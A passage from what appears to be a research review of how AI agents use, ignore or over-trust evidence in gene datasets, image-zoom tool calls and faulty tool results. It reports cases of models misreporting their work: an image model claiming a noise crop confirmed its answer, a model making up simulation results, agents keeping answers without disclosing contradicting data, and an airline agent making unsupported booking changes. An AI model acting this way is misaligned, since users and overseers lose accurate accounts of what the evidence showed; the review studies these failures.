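All this evidence comes from one field and from questions with a few fixed options or a narrow numerical target. The researchers covered only 18 of BAISBench's 193 questions because they had to build and check each altered version by hand. The runs were also short, with a median of five turns on the original data. The experiment therefore tests whether the data affected a final answer, but provides little information about how agents adjust a long investigation.

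### When keeping the old answer is rational

A scientist who sees one strange dataset shouldn't always abandon a well-supported belief. Bayes' rule gives the correct adjustment. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use it as their standard for judging how language models update beliefs. For two competing answers, it can be written as

new odds = old odds × how much more likely the data are under one answer than under the other.

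Suppose a biologist considers PECAM1 50 times as likely as PAX7 to be the endothelial marker. The biologist then sees data that are 20 times as likely if PAX7 is the marker as if PECAM1 is. The new odds are 50/20, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of PECAM1. The biologist should be much less confident than before but should still answer PECAM1, with a probability of about 71%.

The factor of 20 depends on how much the biologist trusts the file. If PECAM1 is the true marker, a file that favours PAX7 must contain an error, such as swapped labels. If one file in 20 has such an error, the factor is about 20. If one in 1,000 does, the factor is about 1,000, and the new odds are 20 to 1 in favour of PAX7. An agent that knows nothing about where a file came from could reasonably use either error rate.

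In one run, Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO was far more active in cone cells than in rod cells, which contradicts basic biology of the eye. It concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from what it already knew. Its suspicion was correct, because Zhang and Li had moved the RHO measurements from rods to cones, but they scored the run as ignoring the evidence. They object that the agents applied such doubts only to results that contradicted the expected answer. A Bayesian would also be somewhat more doubtful of those results, because surprising results are more likely to be errors.

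*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) tests models with altered documents. It warns that following supplied evidence is not always a sign of trustworthiness, because the evidence can be false.

Bayes' rule also predicts the effect of hiding gene names. An agent with no prior preference should follow evidence of 20 to 1, but one with a strong preference may not. The experiment therefore suggests that prior knowledge competed with the data, but it can't show that the agents gave that knowledge too much weight.

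In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. Claude received a table of measurements for 100 genes and had to pick the 20 best targets for cancer drugs. Hiding the gene names changed 16% of the picks on average across four cancers. The change was 10% for a leukaemia with strong signals in the data and 25% for a brain cancer with weak ones, though four cancers are too few to establish a trend. Both sets of picks included the same number of targets of approved drugs, so the names didn't make the picks worse by that standard.

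The instructions told Claude to rank the genes only by the measurements provided. When the gene names were visible, it moved KRAS from fifth place to first in colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs that the table did not mention. KRAS may well deserve first place, but a researcher who wanted a ranking based only on the new data would have received a different one without being told.

Zhang and Li reply to the objection by reporting that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict with the data, whereas a careful scientist would mention one. They also argue that agents should have little reason to doubt a reversal that looks biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Agents followed those reversals in 67% of runs, only slightly above the overall 61%.

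The reply about ordinary reversals is weaker than it looks. The 67% is an average over seven questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a different analysis is also defensible for two of them. Without those two, their results for individual questions give 80% for the remaining five, compared with 58% for the other eleven questions in the set. This is roughly what we would expect if agents were more willing to believe unsurprising data. But the 80% rests on only five questions, and agents always followed the reversal in four of them and never in the fifth.

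The missing mentions of a conflict are better evidence, although, as in the home-robot experiment, they don't prove that the agents overlooked it. The agents' own ratings suggest that many of them noticed something. Only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. Rational doubt can justify keeping PECAM1, but the agent should still report the conflict, because a user needs to know that the data contradict the answer even if the answer is probably right.

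An agent could also fail the PECAM1 test by correctly answering the question as worded. The question is which gene "was used" in a study, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change what the original researchers did. An agent could get the answer right by recalling the study or guessing what the researchers would have used.

It is also unclear whether the agents weighed the evidence in a roughly Bayesian way. To test whether models can do so, Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes and experiments, gave each model the starting probabilities and the reliability of every experiment, and compared its updated beliefs with the exact answer. Without written reasoning, models ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini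 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, after which it came close to the exact answer.

Models can therefore apply Bayes' rule when someone provides the inputs. In the gene experiments, nobody told the agents the odds that a file was wrong, so they would have had to estimate them. Asking the agents for that estimate before showing them the reversed data would help show whether they kept the familiar answer out of reasoned doubt or out of habit.

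### Evidence that agents gather and leave unused

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents handled unaltered results. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas, such as identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure and running physical simulations. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of trajectories and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

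Those percentages come from a sample of about 620 of the 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps in each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. It then drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to a judgement that relied on it. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. Evidence counts as unused if no link leads from it to a later step.

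In one example, an agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It requested a list of molecules with the right formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

That agent missed something important, but the 68% figure also includes much less serious cases. It is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* An agent with a 95% chance of using each observation would still leave at least one unused in about 68% of trajectories with 22 observations (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68).

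The annotation rules probably raise the figure further. The annotator had to count every tool result as evidence, even a confirmation that a file had been saved, which an agent seldom needs to mention again. This may explain why the rate was higher for routine workflows (82%) than for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%). The annotator also had to leave out any link the text didn't clearly support, so it would miss evidence that an agent used without saying so.

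Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts review Claude Sonnet 4.5's annotations of 25 trajectories. The experts agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. This supports the labels and links that Claude produced. However, evidence counts as unused when a link is missing, and reviewers checking a list of existing links could easily overlook a missing one. Claude was also one of the three models under test, so it annotated some of its own work.

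The 26% has a different problem. It is a share of all trajectories, including those where nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis and it had no reason to change its mind. The results for each model give a fuller picture:

| Share of trajectories in which the agent … | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
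| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed table. The appendix text gives different values for some of them, including 4% instead of 41% for Claude's revisions. If the table is right, there were more trajectories in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation than in which it left a contradiction unresolved. Claude was the strongest of the three models and revised its hypotheses most often, but it also left evidence unused most often. It tended to make more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused.

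The unresolved contradictions most closely resemble the reversed data in the gene experiments. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. It explained that simulations can contain errors, which is true, but it had found a specific mismatch and did not test another structure that might fit better.

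N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author of the study, told Science News that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear. That describes the isopropyl ester case well, but it is too strong as a general statement about a model that revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% of trajectories.

The team's other main experiment suggests that an agent's history can strongly influence it. The team started new runs partway through old ones by replaying the earlier steps. In the two chemistry tasks that required testing hypotheses, success fell to 12% or less when agents took over near the end of a failed run, but was much higher when they took over near the end of a successful one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of observations, because the replayed steps also included the earlier agent's reasoning and left the new agent less time to correct earlier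 mistakes.

All three models are now old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best agents of December 2026. The gene experiments used much newer models, and some agents still noticed a problem and kept their answer. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the weakness persists, though they cover a narrower set of tasks.

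Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried to make agents keep track of their beliefs. They asked agents running on GPT-5.5 to explain which crystal structures a simulation method favours. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. It may have changed its mind without recording it, since nothing in its scaffold prompted it to write beliefs down.

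The researchers then gave the agent a register in which every hypothesis has a probability that only new evidence can change. The agent could mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. With this register, it revised its beliefs in both directions. After testing one plausible explanation, it lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.14. But it never overturned a hypothesis whose initial probability was above 0.7.

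Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. An experimenter could test which is correct by reversing the data behind one of these hypotheses and checking whether its probability falls.

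## Image agents given the wrong crop

In the gene experiments, Zhang and Li altered each dataset before the run began, so their results can show that an answer did not follow the data, but not which observation the agent overlooked. Models that zoom into photographs allow a finer test, because each observation is a picture that an experimenter can replace partway through a run.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, an August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, covers six such models, all openly available and small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Each model receives a whole photograph and a question, such as what a glove is made of. It can answer at once or select a rectangle in the photograph and receive an enlarged crop, up to 12 times. Most of the results below come from V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs.

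### Three routes to an answer

Wang and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means changing the first can change the second. The items are the photograph, the question, the call, the returned crop and the answer. The arrows form three routes to the answer. One runs directly from the photograph and the question, because the model sees the whole photograph from the start. Another runs through the content of the crop, and the third runs through the call itself.

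The call itself can affect the answer because it is also text that the model has written. In one run, DeepEyes suggested that the glove was rubber and asked to zoom in "to confirm its material". The researchers returned an image of random noise. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber, without mentioning the noise.

A correct answer could have come by any of the three routes, so the researchers intervened in three ways to separate them.

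### Turning the tool off and replacing every crop

The first intervention turns the tool off. The model keeps the same weights but gets a prompt that doesn't mention tools. The second leaves the tool on, but every call returns a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photograph. The table gives accuracy on V*.

| Model | Tool off | Tool on | Tool on, wrong crops | Calls per question, right → wrong crops |
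|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 |

The tool added between zero and 6.9 points on V*. It can help more on harder searches, such as those in the VisualProbe benchmark, where Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points. But this comparison doesn't show whether a gain came from the crops or from the act of calling the tool.

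Wrong crops barely changed the scores of DeepEyes and Thyme. Thyme made only about one call per ten questions, so the wrong crops could affect few of its answers. DeepEyes made about one call per question, so its nearly unchanged score is much better evidence that it wasn't using the crops. Pixel Reasoner also lost little on V*, but it lost 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, so wrong crops can hurt a model on one benchmark and barely affect it on another.

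Scores fell sharply for the other three models, which often noticed the mismatch and repeated their calls. In the glove example, Mini-o3 concluded that it had missed the glove and chose a new rectangle. Mini-o3 reached the 12-call limit in 84.8% of its runs, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong. Its score was nearly the same in two repeats with other random seeds.

To find out how much of the drop came from unanswered questions, Wang and colleagues reran the test and required models to answer immediately when they reached the limit. Accuracy rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3. All three still scored well below normal, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had lost useful evidence.

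Lost evidence can't explain most of Mini-o3's remaining drop. With the tool off, the model gets no crops and scores 82.3%, about 5.5 points below its normal score, while its forced answers were 51.2 points below. The two Qwen models also scored 11 to 12 points lower with wrong crops than with none. If these models had ignored the useless crops and answered from the original photograph, they should have scored about as well as they did with the tool off. Instead, a history full of irrelevant pictures and failed attempts seems to have misled them.

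The kind of wrong image also mattered. Qwen3-VL-8B did better with obviously broken images than with plausible but unrelated crops. It scored 61.8% when every call returned a plain black image, twice its score with unrelated crops. In one black-image run, its output included an apology for a technical issue with the image, and it went back to the original photograph. Mini-o3, however, did even worse with black images, scoring 13.6%.

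### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention replaces a single crop and measures the effect before the model can act again. Wang and colleagues stop a run just before a call, add the marker that normally opens the model's answer, and read the probability the model gives to each option. They define its confidence as

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option),

which runs from −1 to 1. They take the same reading after the call and its real crop, and again after the same call and an unrelated crop, averaged over three such crops. **Visual Evidence Gain** is the rise in confidence after the real crop minus the rise after the unrelated one:

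(g_real − g_before) − (g_unrelated − g_before) = g_real − g_unrelated.

The effect of the call itself cancels out. The measure needs the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to closed models such as OpenAI's o3.

| Model | Rise after real crop | Rise after unrelated crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with a gain near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
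| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

"Near zero" means less than 0.01 in either direction, and the last digits don't always match because of rounding.

DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after zooming, but 87% of that rise also occurred when the crop was unrelated. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an unrelated crop left confidence unchanged on average, so the whole rise after a real crop depended on what the crop showed. A test that used only real crops would have made DeepEyes appear to benefit twice as much as Qwen3-VL-8B.

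Wang and colleagues attribute the rise after unrelated crops to the call itself. Part of the rise could also come from the first reading, which forces the model to answer when it was about to zoom and may not have been ready. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own similar measure in *When Should a VLM Look?*. The problem doesn't affect Visual Evidence Gain, which takes both readings after the call.

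In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a call is useful without the crop it requests. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same 65,000 example runs. One copy received its crops as usual. The other received a line of text saying that the image had been skipped, in both training and testing. The copy without crops averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, and the copy with crops averaged 69.8%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a call is its text, which states where to look and what to look for while the model can still see the whole photograph.

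The experiment shows that this training produced a model that gained nothing from its crops. It is weaker evidence that the text of the calls helped, because neither copy improved overall on the original model, which averaged 73.9% when answering directly without this training.

### When the model was already confident

A model can examine the crop carefully and still show a gain near zero if it was already confident. If its confidence is 0.97 before it zooms, even a perfect crop can raise that by only 0.03, so the gain will be tiny. If its confidence starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.80 after the real crop and 0.25 after an unrelated one, the gain is 0.55.

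Wang and colleagues call a reading above 0.95 saturated. Qwen3-VL-8B was already saturated at 64% of its calls, where the average gain was about zero. At the other 36%, the average gain was 0.55. The overall gain of 0.198 therefore averages over many calls that could hardly have helped and a smaller number that helped a great deal.

The same explanation doesn't work for DeepEyes. Only 37% of its calls were saturated, and nearly three quarters of the rest still had a gain near zero, even though the crop could have changed the model's confidence.

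For a saturated call, a near-zero gain means that the model didn't need the crop to answer the question, but not that it would have ignored a crop that contradicted its answer. An unrelated piece of the photograph can't test this because it doesn't contradict the answer. An experimenter could instead edit the photograph so that the glove is clearly leather only when enlarged, then check whether the answer changes from rubber to leather. The audit doesn't include this test, which would be the visual equivalent of swapping the gene measurements.

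Saturation here also refers only to confidence in the correct answer. A model that is sure of a wrong answer has a reading near −1, so it has plenty of room to improve. If the reading doesn't change when the model is given a clear crop of the right object, the model has failed to use evidence it needed.

### Calling without looking and looking without planning

Wang and colleagues use these readings to sort whole runs into four groups. Runs with no calls form one group. A run is **calling without looking** if the model was saturated before its first call, or if no crop produced a gain of at least 0.01. A remaining run is **looking without planning** if the model kept calling after it became saturated, or if it used up all its calls. All other runs are **calibrated**.

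| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of runs in the second group, but for different reasons. Based on the paper's counts of saturated first calls, runs in which the model was already confident of the correct answer make up about 65 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 70.7 percentage points. For DeepEyes, such runs make up only about 29 of the 72.8 points. In the other 44, a crop might have helped the model but didn't.

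The label "calling without looking" is also wrong for some runs. A crop that makes the model less confident in the right answer has a negative gain, so a run containing only such crops gets this label even though the model looked at them and was misled. This happened with Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best crop in an incorrect run had an average gain of −0.43. Such runs account for at most about 5 of the model's 70.7 points.

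The models' written reasoning gives some independent support for the label. In about 58% of the runs in this group, the model's reasoning before the call included the answer it later gave, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

Looking without planning is mainly a problem for Mini-o3. Its average gain fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call onwards. Some of that decline is expected, since a model makes more calls on hard questions. Mini-o3's failure to stop is harder to justify. In a larger set of 1,528 runs with ordinary crops, 20 reached the call limit and all 20 ended without an answer, although guessing would not have lowered the model's average score.

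The researchers then calculated how much each group contributed to the accuracy gained from the tool. For Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated runs contributed 7.6 points, and the other groups together slightly reduced the total to 6.9. For Mini-o3, calibrated runs contributed 3.3 of 5.5 points. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that the tool appears to help generally because the average score improves, although the benefit is concentrated in a minority of runs.

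Part of that pattern follows from the definitions. A run counts as calibrated only if at least one crop raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so selecting calibrated runs tends to select those in which the tool helped. The shares of runs in each group are therefore more informative than the breakdown of the accuracy gain. The differences between models also appeared on 800 questions from a second benchmark, HR-Bench-4K, where calling without looking made up 85.6% of runs for DeepEyes, 58.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 25.8% for Mini-o3.

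Peng and colleagues found a similar order with a stricter test. They count a call as spurious unless the correct answer scores higher, by a set margin, with the real crop than it does when the model answers immediately or gets a random crop. On V*, 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls were spurious, compared with 40.7% of Mini-o3's.

### Is the reward to blame?

Developers train most of these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to how its own runs turn out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fault comes from rewarding only the final answer. A run that answers correctly because of a crop earns the same reward as one that answers correctly after an irrelevant crop. Training therefore doesn't favour the first, and it doesn't penalise extra calls in a run that ends with a correct answer.

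The researchers present this as a hypothesis and don't test it. Comparing the released models gives it little support, because several were trained with other rewards. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three rewards: one for a correct answer, one for interpreting the tool's results correctly, and one for making roughly the number of calls that a larger model had judged appropriate for the task. The developers added the third because early models had learned to make a single call on every task to satisfy the first two. The third reward may itself encourage needless zooming, since the target number of calls depends on the task and not on whether the model already knows the answer.

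DeepEyes also received a bonus for correct runs that used a tool, according to *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026). Mini-o3, the model that Peng and colleagues describe as trained on outcomes alone, has by far the largest share of calibrated runs. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict, but the models differ in too many other ways for it to be a refutation.

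Wang and colleagues cite *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as outside support. *TACO* gave each run credit based on the difference between the model's answer before its first tool call and its answer after the last. A change from wrong to right earned credit, and no change earned none. During training, responses became shorter than under an ordinary answer-only reward, which Feng and colleagues interpret as the model learning to crop only when needed. But the before-and-after comparison includes the effects of making the call and of the reasoning that follows, so it can't show whether the cropped image itself made the difference.

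Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on example runs from Mini-o3, then trained separate copies of it further on the same questions with different rewards. All figures are for the V* benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy | Calls per question | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example runs only | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Then a reward for the answer only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Then an added reward when the call and what followed turned a wrong answer right | 85.1% | 2.45 | 62.9% |
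| Then an added reward for calls that were both needed and used, and a charge for others | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The model learned to make spurious calls through imitation, before reinforcement learning began. Rewarding only the answer reduced the number of calls by about a third, but most of the remaining calls were still spurious. Wang and colleagues were right that such a reward has trouble distinguishing useful calls from empty ones, but in this experiment the reward didn't cause the spurious calls.

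The last row should be read with some caution because the measure of spurious calls uses the same two comparisons as the reward. Peng and colleagues therefore also ran a check that doesn't use their scoring rule, in which they stopped each model after its first crop and made it answer. The results support the same conclusion. With a real crop instead of a random one, accuracy was 1.7 points higher for the model trained on answers alone and 11.0 points higher for the model trained with their new reward.

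An earlier study, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), helps explain what the answer-only reward does teach. It tested two models at 21 points during training, with the tool on and off. Most of the improvement also appeared with the tool off, so the models had mainly become better at answering from the whole photograph. With training, the tool also caused fewer errors on questions the models would have got right without it, but they improved little at using it to correct answers they would have got wrong.

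The choice of training questions may matter as much as the reward. Under an answer-only reward, the advantage of making a call is

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call).

If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time with or without zooming, the advantage of zooming is zero, and a reward only for correct answers neither encourages nor discourages it. If zooming raises the model's accuracy from 30% to 80%, the advantage is 0.5, and the same reward favours zooming. A model trained mostly on the first kind of question would learn little about when a crop is useful.

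Cui and colleagues used this idea to improve tool use without changing the reward. They continued the model's own reasoning several times with a tool's result and several times without it, and labelled a question repairable if the result raised the success rate by at least half. They then trained the model on questions of which at least 40% were repairable. It scored 84.3% on V*, compared with 81.5% for a model given ordinary answer-only training on the same data, and it also scored higher on the other benchmarks.

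Those are accuracy scores, so they don't show that the model relied more on its tools' output. The tools also included a text reader and a chart reader, as well as cropping. Still, the scores suggest that an answer-only reward can work better when the questions require looking. Training four copies of one model, one for each combination of reward and question set, and then swapping their crops would show how much each change contributes.

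## Tools that return false results

A tool can return an outdated record, a wrong number or the answer to a different question, so an agent should not trust every observation. When this happens, an agent that depends on its observations can do worse than one that ignores them. Some of the image models, for example, scored lower with irrelevant crops than with no crops.

### One false result in an honest run

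*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests how much damage a single false result does. The researchers took successful runs by *ReAct*-style agents on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. In each run, they replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a false one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They collected 3,175 altered runs, using three models and six kinds of replacement.

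Agents still gave the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but in about five of every eight of these recoveries (54.8% of all judged runs), they didn't acknowledge that the earlier result was wrong. Recovery rates depended most on the model, ranging from 94 to 98% for gpt-4.1 and from 71 to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent but wrong.

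An agent can recover silently when a later search returns the true fact and the agent uses it without mentioning the contradiction. It may also have already known the answer, since even GPT-3.5 could answer more than a third of these questions without tools. The 12.5% of runs that failed are also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose runs that had succeeded, and some of those would probably have failed on a second attempt even with accurate results.

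Silent recovery matters more when an agent can change records. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes a test in which a lookup fails just when an airline agent needs it to justify changing a booking. The test then checks whether anything else the agent saw supports the change. Some agents completed the task but made changes that their observations didn't support. A grader that checks only the final database could pass such a run.

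### Error messages and wrong values

*Tools Fail* (2024) was an early test of whether models notice a false result when no error message comes with it. It gave language models a broken calculator, and they often accepted its wrong answers.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares such silent faults with obvious ones. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally, except that a tool that had disappeared stayed unavailable. A language model that did not know whether there had been a fault then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

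| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three faults that came with an error message almost equally often, although these faults call for different responses. They noticed wrong values much less often. The paper concludes that agents watch for error messages and pay less attention to the content of results.

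Some of the missed values may have been impossible to catch. The researchers changed numbers by 20 to 60%, and a share price that is 20% too high can still seem plausible to an agent that has nothing to compare it with.

The last column shows why a test of this kind needs repeated runs without any fault. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that rate, the effect of a wrong value is too small to separate from chance, and only the missing tool clearly did harm. If we assumed that fault-free runs always agree, a wrong value would seem to ruin almost 40% of runs.

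Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions treated results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. The paper interprets this to mean that extra reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a result. But the judge relied on what an agent said, so it would have missed a model that noticed the fault and changed course without saying so.

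Telling two of the models in the prompt to check every result did not help them notice more wrong values. They noticed 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Flagging a suspicious result works better than only telling agents to inspect unexpected results. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), software checked for silent faults and attached a notice to suspicious tool results. Four models completed 35 of 320 workflows without the notices and 90 of 320 with them. The prompt included the instruction to inspect unexpected results in both conditions. This supports the view that agents respond to a fault once it is labeled. But the notices also listed substitute tools, which may explain part of the gain.

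Smaller models can struggle even with explicit errors. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) returned an error such as a timeout on the first tool call and checked whether the model recovered on its next turn. Such errors reduced accuracy by roughly 30% across 21 models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

### ToolMaze: four faults in the same task

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze to measure whether agents find another way when a tool lets them down. Each task is a graph in which arrows show which tool's output feeds into which other tool. There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

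- a single chain of tools with no alternatives
- a chain in which one step has a substitute
- a chain in which a whole sequence of tools can replace another sequence
- a longer task, averaging 11 calls, with several such choices

Because the researchers built the graphs before writing the user's request, they could list every valid route in advance and place the fault where the agent was bound to meet it. If two tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first.

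An explicit fault returns an error message, while an implicit fault returns a normal-looking response with wrong content. Either kind can be transient, meaning a retry will work, or permanent. One of the paper's examples runs a single task through all four combinations. The task is a simple chain, and the fault occurs in `convert_datetime`, which has no substitute. The last column gives the average recovery rate across all tasks for the nine models tested.

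| Fault in `convert_datetime` | What a successful model did | What a failing model did | Average recovery, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | Retried and got a result | Gave up on the tool after one call | 81.4% |
| Explicit, permanent | Stopped | Went on to call later tools | 38.1% |
| Implicit, transient | Noticed the bad data and retried | Accepted the data and passed it on | 27.7% |
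| Implicit, permanent | Noticed that the data stayed bad and stopped | Recognised the bad data but called a later tool anyway | 17.6% |

A run counts as a recovery if the agent responds validly to the fault, by retrying, taking another route, or stopping when no route is left. In the last failure in the table, unlike the third, the model understood its observation but carried on with its plan anyway.

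Average recovery was 59.8% for the two explicit faults and 22.6% for the two implicit ones. This is a fall of 37 percentage points, or more than 60% in relative terms, although the paper describes it as a fall of about 37%. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate the false results, with instructions to make errors that common sense alone should expose. Examples include a negative price, a count of ten next to an empty list, and weather for Tokyo in reply to a question about Beijing.

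Agents may appear to trust false results partly because they are following instructions. ToolMaze's standard prompt instructs them to complete every part of the task and never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. It doesn't forbid retries, but it does little to encourage agents to question a result or stop.

The recovery rates in the table come from a second prompt, which keeps those rules but warns that tools may return bad data. It tells the agent to check that values make sense and to stop and report if no tool can do the job. For implicit, transient faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate from 8% to 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5% to 30%. The added line in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* had a much smaller effect, perhaps because ToolMaze's errors are more obvious and its prompt explains what to do about them. These models could evidently detect many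 of the false results but did not look for them by default.

Zhu and colleagues also report that agents waste many calls while trying to recover from implicit faults. Their measure doesn't establish this. The cost of a successful run is

1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls made),

so an agent that needs four calls and makes eight has a cost of 0.5. Every failed run has a cost of 1. An agent that accepts a false value and finishes in the minimum number of calls therefore gets the worst possible score without wasting any.

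The paper's last main result is that, across six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks, 3.66 times the 4.88-point gain in recovery. Six models from different developers are a weak basis for such a trend, because they differ in much more than size. Two of them belong to the same Qwen3.5 family, and they performed almost equally well on both measures even though one is about 11 times as large as the other. With the standard prompt, the larger model succeeded on 42.0% of fault-free tasks and the smaller one on 41.5%. Their average recovery rates were 29.6% and 29.5%.

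ToolMaze's tools are simulations written for the benchmark. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds noise to existing agent benchmarks while keeping their tasks solvable, and finds that models are sensitive to noise there as well. The noise includes faulty tool results and confusing or contradictory user instructions. Agents may also trust user messages too much, so a test that corrupts only tool results covers part of the problem.

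### When a tool contradicts a correct belief

If an agent already has the right answer, believing a false tool result can only hurt its accuracy. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, looked for this harm in an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as a text reader and an object detector. They made the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. Otherwise the answer stayed the same.

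The researchers then had a vision-language model check a sample of tool results against the images. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's result was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

Without a comparison, it is unclear whether the 13.9% of right answers that turned wrong after false results are evidence of over-trust. The overall figures imply that at least 11% of right answers turned wrong after a call of any kind, since at most 88.2% of answers can have been right beforehand, so 13.9% is not clearly higher than usual. The labels are also unreliable, because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of cases.

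A controlled experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues chose images containing a particular object and told the model either that a detector had found the object or that it had not. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993 after the true report and 0.142 after the false one. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the average after the false report to 0.461.

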